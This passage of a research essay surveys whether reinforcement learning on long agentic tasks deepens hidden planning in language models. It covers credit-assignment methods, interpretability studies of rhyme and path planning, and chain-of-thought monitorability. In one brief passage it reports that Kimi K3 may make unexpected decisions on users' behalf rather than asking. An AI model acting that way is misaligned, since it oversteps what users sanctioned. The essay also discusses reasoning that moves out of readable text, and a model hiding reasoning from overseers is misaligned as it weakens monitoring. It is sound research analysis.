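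With so little information per episode, training can probably strengthen something the pretrained model already does occasionally more easily than it can build a new search procedure from nothing. Some researchers think RL mostly strengthens existing behavior in language models. Cursor disagrees, at least for its own model. During training, the agent got better on average and also solved more tasks at least once when given several tries, which Cursor takes as a sign that it could reach new solutions. However, a solution the model found once in a thousand tries before training would also look new if it became common.

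### Credit for single steps

Longer episodes also make the signal noisier. In the failed attempt at the leap-year bug, suppose the agent's chance of success rose from 3/8 to 3/4 when it found the faulty line, then fell to 1/20 when it broke the other function. Ideally, training would judge each step against the chance of success at that moment. GRPO judges every step against the group's average success rate from the start of the task, so each step after that mistake scores −0.77, even though the attempt was by then almost bound to fail whatever the agent did.

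*From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the extra noise grows with the square of the gap between GRPO's baseline and the best one. In a task where the agent answers questions by searching for documents, this gap could get much larger as the agent was allowed more turns. PPO learns a value function to estimate the chance of success at each step. It trained more slowly but more steadily than GRPO, which sometimes collapsed.

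Their own method, *hindsight policy optimization* (HPO), works out a separate score for each step:

1. It collects all the steps from the agent's attempts, and a second set of steps that come only from successful attempts.
2. A small language model turns each step and its context into a list of numbers, so that steps with similar meanings are close together.
3. HPO looks for a scoring function v that makes the successful steps score as far above the average step as possible, without giving very different scores to steps that are close together:

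$$\max_v\; \big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{successful}}[v]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}[v]\big), \qquad |v(x)-v(y)|\le \text{distance}(x,y)$$

4. It standardizes these scores and mixes them with GRPO's, with a weight of one third for its own and two thirds for GRPO's.

Comparing actions by meaning matters because a language model rarely writes exactly the same thing twice. If every wording counted as a separate action, almost no action would occur often enough to show whether it helps.

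In one example, the agent had to give the year of the earlier of two documentaries. It searched for one film, then the other, gave the right year in the wrong format, and corrected the format after an error message. GRPO gave all four steps +1.29. HPO's own scores were +0.42, +0.22, −0.47 and +0.38, so only the badly formatted answer scored below zero. But with the usual mixture of the two scores, that answer would still get about +0.70, compared with +1.00 for the first search, so training would still encourage the mistake, only less strongly.

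| Method | Search questions, 3B model | Search questions, 7B model | Crafting game, 3B model | Crafting game, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 34.6% | 40.5% | 76% | 89% |
| GRPO | 34.7% | 39.5% | 81% | 87% |
| HPO with the agent's current successes | 37.5% | 44.1% | 84% | 93% |
| HPO with stored successes | 39.2% | 43.9% | 86% | 93% |

HPO did better in every column and added less than 1% to the training time. However, the version with stored successes had the advantage of being able to use eight correct solutions per question that GRPO and PPO didn't have. The search questions also allowed only four turns and the crafting game 30, so it is unclear how well the method would work on tasks with 300 turns.

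HPO uses hindsight during training. The agent can raise its score by habitually taking steps that resemble successful ones, without predicting where they lead.

### Getting every step right

Reward for finishing a long task also teaches skills that have little to do with planning. One is simply getting each step right. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, consider a model that gets each step right with probability p and can't repair its mistakes. It completes t steps with probability pᵗ, so the length at which it succeeds half the time is

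$$H_{0.5}=\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}.$$

If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9% accuracy, that rises to about 693 steps, so the model can handle a task ten times as long without planning further ahead.

To test this skill alone, Sinha and colleagues gave models both the plan and the knowledge they needed. Each model received a list that paired common five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn it was given one word and had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But without written reasoning, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the first group, had less than a 50% chance of still being right after 15 turns.

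By the formula, an even chance of success at 15 turns means an average accuracy of about 95.5% per step, well below the model's accuracy on the first turn. Its accuracy fell during the task, partly because the text grew longer, but the researchers also found that mistakes led to more mistakes. When they put wrong totals in the record of earlier turns, models did worse at turn 100, and their performance fell further as the number of wrong totals rose. Very large models performed well with a long record of correct totals, but errors in the record still made them less accurate.

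Qwen3 models that RL had trained to reason before answering didn't have this problem, even when every earlier total was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that RL may train a model to produce the right answer instead of the most likely continuation of the text. But these models' context also excluded their reasoning from earlier turns, which could have made them less dependent on what came before. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

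Written reasoning also let models do many more steps in a single answer. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't reliably add up four numbers, while its reasoning version, R1, managed over 100. GPT-5, the best model tested in 2025, reached 2,176. All of this progress was on long tasks that required no planning, because the researchers supplied the plan.

In real tasks, unlike the running total, an agent can often notice a mistake and fix it. If it makes a mistake on 1% of steps but fixes nine out of ten, only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error. By the same formula, learning to check its work would raise the task length it can complete half the time from 69 steps to 693, as would making a tenth as many mistakes.

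### One problem or two

Training on short tasks may not help much with long ones. *R-HORIZON* (2025) chains mathematics problems together much as *H1* does. RL on single problems raised a model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 problems by 36.6 percentage points, but raised its accuracy on chained pairs of these problems by only 9.1 points.

Pairs are harder because both answers have to be right, but that doesn't explain the difference. A gain of 36.6 points on single problems should have added about 13 points on pairs if the model had started at zero (0.366² ≈ 0.13), and more if it had started higher.

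A separate experiment compared training on single problems with training on pairs. The middle column below shows the square of the accuracy on single problems, which estimates the share of pairs the model would solve if chaining them added no difficulty.

| Training | Single problems solved | Pairs expected | Pairs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 48.3% | 23% | 16.4% |
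| Single problems | 57.9% | 34% | 16.7% |
| Pairs, reward for the last answer | 65.4% | 43% | 34.1% |
| Pairs, reward only if both are right | 64.6% | 42% | 38.8% |

Training on pairs of problems closed most of the gap and also improved performance on single problems. The prompt again gives the order of the problems, so the model doesn't have to choose a plan. Before training, its main difficulty was dividing its effort among them. Models in the study tended to use too many tokens on the early problems, stop before the end, and look for errors only in the problem they were working on. After training on chains, the model divided its tokens more evenly and looked further back for errors.

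In *R-HORIZON*, training on pairs of linked problems worked better when the reward required both answers to be right than when it depended only on the last one. Models sometimes got the last answer right after a mistake on the first problem, which should have been impossible because the second problem depended on the first answer. The paper suggests that the models may have seen the problems before. In such cases, rewarding only the last answer reinforces the faulty work.

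### Leaving good notes

When an attempt becomes too long for the context window, the agent has to continue from a summary. Cursor's agent writes its own summaries and can do so several times in a hard task. Each summary gets the same reward as everything else in the attempt, so training favours summaries that help the agent finish. Cursor found that this reduced errors compared with asking the model for a summary in a separate prompt.

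Two examples show how an agent's summaries can go wrong. In *CompactionRL* (2026), an agent that had no RL training on its summaries recorded an old database failure as the current test status, although a later run had succeeded. It kept debugging the resolved problem and failed the task. In *AutoCompact* (2026), an agent that had only learned to imitate examples recorded an unresolved syntax error and then proposed to finish anyway. After RL, it proposed to check its work before submitting, and that attempt passed. These are single cases, but they show why summaries matter more in longer tasks. A good summary lets the agent continue without remembering how it got there. It usually includes a next step, so writing it can also involve some planning.

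### When does foresight earn extra reward?

An outcome reward favours whatever raises the chance of success. For the leap-year bug, the agent can try an edit, run its own tests and undo the edit if they fail. Software is forgiving in this way, whereas one bad push in Sokoban can ruin a level. The features of the task therefore decide what the reward mostly teaches:

| Feature of the training task | What it favours |
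|---|---|
| Many routine steps in a row | Reliability |
| Tests the agent can rerun and edits it can undo | Error recovery |
| More work than fits in the context window | Note-taking |
| Actions the agent can't undo, slow tests, or early choices that shape later work | Foresight |

Limits on turns and time add some pressure towards foresight, since an agent with 300 turns can't try everything. Cursor also subtracts a penalty for effort,

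$$C(x)=\frac{(1+kx)^{1-q}-1}{k(1-q)},$$

where x combines the number of tokens, tool calls and turns, and k and q set the shape of the curve. Each further unit of effort costs (1 + kx)^(−q), which gets smaller as the attempt goes on. The penalty therefore rewards finding a short route, but it presses hardest on easy tasks. It also charges for written thinking, which gives the model a slight incentive to do more of its thinking in its activations.

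Even when planning ahead helps, these agents can do much of it in text. DeepSeek-V4 keeps its earlier reasoning when a new user message arrives. According to the passage of its report reproduced in *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026), this gives the model one continuous chain of thought over a long task. Moonshot AI warns that Kimi K3's output can become very unstable if the surrounding program doesn't pass the model's earlier reasoning back to it. Both models probably rely on this text to keep track of their work, including their planned next steps.

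Moonshot also reports that because K3's training emphasized long and difficult tasks, the model may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when it meets a minor problem or an unclear request. This resembles the agent Soares predicted, which gets past obstacles on its way to a goal. But it could also be a simple habit. If nobody answers questions during training, an agent that stops to ask earns no reward, while one that guesses and carries on sometimes succeeds.

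## Has this training deepened planning inside language models?

Nobody has yet shown that RL on long tasks makes a language model plan more in its activations. The studies that look inside language models mostly test very short plans, such as choosing a rhyme a few words early, and usually compare models of different sizes rather than models trained on tasks of different lengths. Other studies measure how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning. They cover much newer models, but something other than planning could explain a good result.

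### Two conditions for a hidden plan

Agents can plan in their chain of thought, where people can read it. *Latent planning* happens without any writing. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, define it by two conditions. The model must have an internal representation of a later word or idea that

- causes the model to produce that word or idea, with at least one other token coming first (*forward planning*), and
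- causes the model to write something beforehand that makes the word or idea fit (*backward planning*).

In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. This meets the first condition. But the model could predict "is" without representing "Austin", so the representation probably doesn't meet the second.

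Many earlier studies only checked whether a probe could read a future word from a model's activations. This isn't enough to show planning, because a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 has predictable output and no need to plan. As Bush and colleagues did for Sokoban, Hanna and Ameisen checked whether models use what a probe reads. They had models read the first sentence of a story and introduce an animal in the next one. With Llama-3-8B, a probe could often tell which of four animals was coming. They then replaced the activations the probe had read with activations from a prompt that led to a different animal. In every model they tested, the story switched to that animal less than 10% of the time.

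Latent planning is a weaker requirement than internal search, because a model could meet both conditions for it with a single target word, without evaluating any alternatives. But a network that searched and then acted on the result would normally meet them too, so they are a reasonable first test for search.

### An accountant and one dog

The simplest tests require planning one word ahead. A model that continues "Someone who handles financial records is" has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". If the prompt says that there were five dogs and four went away, the model has to choose between "is" and "are" before it writes the number that remain. Hanna and Ameisen tried both tasks on Qwen-3 models of different sizes.

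| Parameters | Writes "an" when needed | Writes "is" when needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | Never | Rarely |
| 4 billion | Sometimes | Slightly less often than chance |
| 8 billion | More often, but unreliably | Always |
| 14 billion | Over 80% of the time | Always |

The small models got the number of remaining dogs right but didn't use it to choose the verb, so they wrote things like "there are 1 dog".

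To find out what the larger models did differently, the researchers used *transcoders*, separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as a long list of *features*. Most features are zero at any moment, and each ideally stands for one concept. In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active before it wrote the article. Setting such features to zero made the model less likely to write "an" where it was needed. When a model had failed, multiplying their strength by five made "an" much more likely, while strengthening random features did not.

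The features worked mostly through other features that promote "an". When the researchers held those other features fixed, the effect was much weaker. So the model represents the noun, that representation activates features that promote the right article, and the model outputs that article. This meets both conditions, but it involves nothing like a comparison of alternatives.

The models did much worse in Spanish, where they had to choose between "el" and "la" before a noun. None wrote "la" in more than 60% of the cases that needed it. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models have separate planning abilities for separate tasks, and learn each one sooner when its task is common and matters more for predicting text.

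### Where does a rhyme come from?

Rhyming verse can test for longer plans, because a poet can choose the rhyme first and then write a line that leads to it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model began the second line. It ended that line with "like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, it wrote "a powerful habit" instead. The words before the rhyme changed to suit the new ending, so Haiku met both conditions.

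Smaller models can rhyme without doing this. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the same line to Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They checked its activations at every word and found that the features for "habit" had an effect only when the model was about to write that word.

Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen-3 models 985 opening lines of poetry, and the 14-billion-parameter model produced a proper rhyme about 60% of the time. It usually started the second line with little planning. Near the end, features that detect the approaching end of a line of poetry became active and caused the model to attend to the first line for the rhyming sound. When the researchers strengthened these features early in the line, most models rhymed more than two tokens too soon.

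They then weakened the features for the original sound at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different sound. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is forward planning. The earlier words of the second line also changed, but they didn't lead up to the new rhyme. A model steered towards that rhyme was just as likely to produce it after the original words as after the changed ones.

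The models showed hints of backward planning over a few words. In some couplets, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". In an ordinary story, strengthening this feature could make the model write that a girl saw a cat in the night, instead of that she saw a cat and followed it. But even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of such attempts produced a coherent sentence that contained the word and whose wording had changed to fit it.

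Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied larger models from three families. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break could predict the coming rhyme much better than a probe one token later. To test whether the models used this information, they replaced the activations at the line break with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this produced the other rhyme up to 63% of the time. The test used only five pairs of prompts, so the true figure could plausibly be between 48% and 78%.

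In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the same replacement had almost no effect. These models rely on the last word of the first line throughout, so changing that word's activations changes the rhyme. Llama-3.1-70B has more than twice as many parameters as Gemma-3-27B, so size alone can't explain the difference. In Gemma, about 90% of the effect came from five attention heads, which are components that move information from one position to another.

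| Model | What controls the rhyme | Do earlier words lead up to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Features at the line break | Yes |
| Gemma-2-2B | Features just before the final word | No |
| Qwen-3, 8 and 14 billion | Sound features at the end of the first line | Rarely |
| Gemma-3-27B | Activations at the line break | Not tested |
| Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B | Last word of the first line | Not tested |

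Bigger models plan more within the Qwen-3 family, but the pattern is uneven across families. All of these plans are far shorter than a programming task of several hundred tool calls.

### Routes the model didn't take

Search requires considering alternatives, and a rhyme test with one target word can't show whether a model does this. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on a task that can. Each prompt listed, in random order, the connections in a random network of numbered points, and the model had to write a path from point 1 to point 2. There were two correct paths and a decoy path that shared no points with them.

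The researchers compressed the model's activations into a small set of codes and calculated the *mutual information* between these codes and each path, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. They used activations from before the model wrote its answer, in cases where the answer was right. For paths of four points, these activations held 7.6 times as much information about the correct path the model didn't choose as about the decoy. For paths of six points, the ratio was only 1.45, though the model also solved far fewer of these (60% compared with 92%).

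The models had therefore computed something about a route they never wrote down. They might have compared routes, but they could also have marked every point that lies on some path to the goal and then stepped to any marked neighbour, which requires no comparison. The researchers didn't edit the activations to test whether the unused route affected the model's choice, so the result meets neither of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions.

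The same study suggests that how far ahead a model looks can depend on the task. When the models completed sentences in an invented grammar, the information that early activations held about later choices fell to about a fifth by the tenth token. In path-finding, it did not fall steadily, and for short paths the activations held more information about the second intermediate point than about the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compare this to working backwards from the goal. The models learned this pattern by predicting text, without any RL. Training them to predict several tokens at a time made no consistent difference.

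### What does tuning add?

After pretraining, developers usually tune a model to follow instructions. Comparing the model before and after tuning can show whether tuning creates plans or improves existing ones. Nainani and colleagues made this comparison on Gemma-2-2B, using 60 short programming tasks that the tuned version could solve. They counted a feature as a plan if it represented a later token and if suppressing it changed the next token, changed at least one token on the way to the later one, and removed the later token from the answer.

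On the 24 tasks where the method gave a clear result, the tuned model planned in 13 and improvised in 11. The base model solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. If its six failures had fallen at random among the 24 tasks, all six would have been planned tasks only about 1.3% of the time. But the sample is very small, and the researchers chose only tasks the tuned model could solve, so the base model could not have scored higher.

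The failures are informative, though. One task was to compute the number of balls in a triangular pyramid with n layers, which is

$$\frac{n(n+1)(n+2)}{6}.$$

Before the tuned model wrote the first bracket, its features for the "2" in the last factor were already active. The same features were active in the base model, along with features for a minus sign that belonged to a wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, the base model wrote the correct formula. In this case, tuning seems to have settled a competition between two existing plans, a little like the competing routes in the Sokoban networks. In another task, the model had to arrange digits into the largest possible number. The tuned model planned to sort the digits, while the base model planned to use Python's "max" function, and the researchers found no sign of the better plan in the base model.

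Hanna and Ameisen found mixed results when they compared base and tuned versions of Qwen-3. The base versions were slightly better at choosing "an". On the dog problems, only the tuned versions learned to write "is" reliably, although the base versions could also work out the number. They think this reflects the training data, since "a" and "an" are very common in ordinary text and tuning concentrates on mathematics. So tuning can strengthen a one-word plan when the tuning data requires it.

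Neither study isolates the effect of RL on long tasks. Instruction tuning mostly involves short answers, and the plans in both studies span a few tokens.

### Better paths without search

In theory, RL can make a model much better at planning problems without making it search. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) studies a model that has to write a path between two given points in a network. Unlike in the previous task, the prompt doesn't describe the network, so the model has to learn it from examples, like someone working out a city's bus routes from other people's journeys.

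Supervised training teaches the model to imitate recorded journeys. Let N_{i,j,k} be how many times a journey to target i went from stop j to stop k. The model that fits the recordings best chooses the next stop with probability

$$P(k \mid i,j)=\frac{N_{i,j,k}}{\sum_{k'}N_{i,j,k'}}.$$

Suppose ten recorded journeys to the airport passed through the market, and seven of them went on to the station. The model will then choose the station 70% of the time. If no journey to the airport passed through the market, training leaves the model's choice there arbitrary. That holds even if the recordings include one trip from the market to the station and another from the station to the airport, because imitation doesn't combine them.

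Wang and colleagues prove that when RL gives a reward of 1 for a valid path and 0 for anything else, its simplest form makes the same updates as supervised training on the valid paths the model has just produced. RL's advantage comes from exploration, since the model keeps trying new paths and some of them work. In their tests on a network of 100 points, RL improved accuracy on pairs of points the model hadn't trained on, while further supervised training on the original data reduced it.

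But the model's answers also became less varied. Even after it got every training problem right, its answers kept narrowing until it gave only one path for each pair, and its accuracy on new pairs fell. A penalty for moving too far from the original model preserved variety but limited how accurate the model could become.

The proofs assume that the next step depends only on the current point and the target, which makes the model a reactive policy with the goal as an input. The small transformers in the experiments behaved mostly this way too. One version, trained by Q-learning with feedback on every step, learned to give each possible next point k a score of

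$$A_{j,k}+R_{i,k}-1.$$

A_{j,k} is 1 if the current point j connects directly to k, and R_{i,k} is 1 if the target i can be reached from k. Otherwise they are 0. A point k scores 1 only if both values are 1. The model had stored which points lead where, so it could find a long path by looking up one step at a time. Better results on long tasks are therefore weak evidence that an agent searches internally.

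Hanna and Ameisen suggest why RL might increase the pressure to plan. In pretraining, a model continues from real text. If it fails to plan for "accountant" and predicts "a", training corrects that token and then supplies "an", so the mistake doesn't affect what follows. In RL, the model has to continue from its own words, including its mistakes. The researchers haven't tested this idea. For programming agents, which can usually undo their edits and plan in writing, the extra pressure may be small.

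### How much can a model do without writing?

Another way to approach the question is to test what models can do without writing out their reasoning. *Think Fast*, a paper from June 2026, did this and measured the length of each task by how long it takes a person. GPT-5.5 could handle tasks of about three minutes, and the length that models can manage has doubled roughly once a year. For models that can reason in writing, the length has doubled about every 182 days, according to METR, an organization that tests AI systems. At those rates, the length grows fourfold in two years without written reasoning and about sixteenfold with it.

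The gap between the two suggests that most of the recent progress on long tasks depends on models writing out their work. The comparison is rough, since METR's agents can also use tools and learn from the results. Three minutes of human work also doesn't measure planning, because a person might spend that time on arithmetic or remembering, and a model might already know the answer.

The slower trend still shows that something is improving what models can do without writing. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) connects this improvement to pretraining, and specifically to lower *perplexity*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gives the correct tokens in a text of N tokens the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its perplexity is

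$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ln p_n\right).$$

OpenAI found that base models with lower perplexity, meaning they assign higher probability to the correct next token, reason better without a chain of thought, and that some changes to a model's architecture help too. It links RL instead to how well a model can control what its chain of thought shows. This doesn't rule out that RL also improves unwritten reasoning.

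draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that a base model's perplexity strongly predicts what the finished model can do without writing. The correlation can't identify the cause, however. Models with lower perplexity are often larger and have more layers, which gives them more room to compute before each token. The post also mentions reports that GPT-6 Astra is a *looped transformer*, which passes its activations through the same layers more than once. The Sokoban networks did this too, and extra passes improved their plans, so this kind of design might make longer internal searches possible.

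OpenAI's published perplexity figures for its own models offer a rough natural experiment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that perplexity changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Perplexity then improved a great deal between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2.

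If unwritten reasoning improved while perplexity stayed flat, lower perplexity can't explain the improvement, but RL, architecture or tuning data might. If unwritten reasoning stalled, RL probably did little for it. The perplexity figures are imperfect, though, because OpenAI measured them on a small amount of text and changed how its models divide text into tokens during this period.

Open models show a similar pattern in general ability. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, compared 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He predicted each model's score on a broad index of capabilities from its base model's perplexity and its release date. At the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open models. So much of the progress comes from something other than better text prediction.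 But these models can write out their reasoning, and improvements in that written reasoning could account for the entire gain at fixed perplexity.

### The missing experiment

To find out whether long tasks deepen latent planning, researchers would have to train copies of one base model with RL on tasks of different lengths. Path-finding would suit this well because researchers could set the number of steps and the number of correct routes separately. One copy might be trained on 4-step paths and another on 40-step paths, with the same kinds of graph and a reward only for a complete, valid path.

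An attempt at a 40-step path takes about ten times as many tokens as an attempt at a short one. With equal computation, the copy trained on short paths would therefore make about ten times as many attempts and get about ten times as many rewards. A difference between the two copies could then simply reflect how much feedback each received, so a second pair of copies should be trained on equal numbers of successful attempts.

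Two more comparisons would help separate the possible causes. The first would train a copy of the model to imitate the successful trajectories of the copy trained on long tasks, which would show whether RL adds anything beyond better examples. The second would run each kind of training with and without written reasoning. If plans appear in the activations only when the model can't write, then the chain of thought relieves the pressure to plan internally that the alignment argument describes.

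After training, the researchers would test every copy on the same new problems. They would look for features that represent a later point on the path, suppress or replace them, and check whether the model changes both its destination and the steps leading there. To test for search, they would also have to weaken the route the model would normally take and see whether it switches to another valid route that it had already represented. Tools for these tests exist. Hanna and Ameisen's transcoders cover Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, and their experiments take about a day on a single large graphics processor, so most of the expense would come from training the copies.
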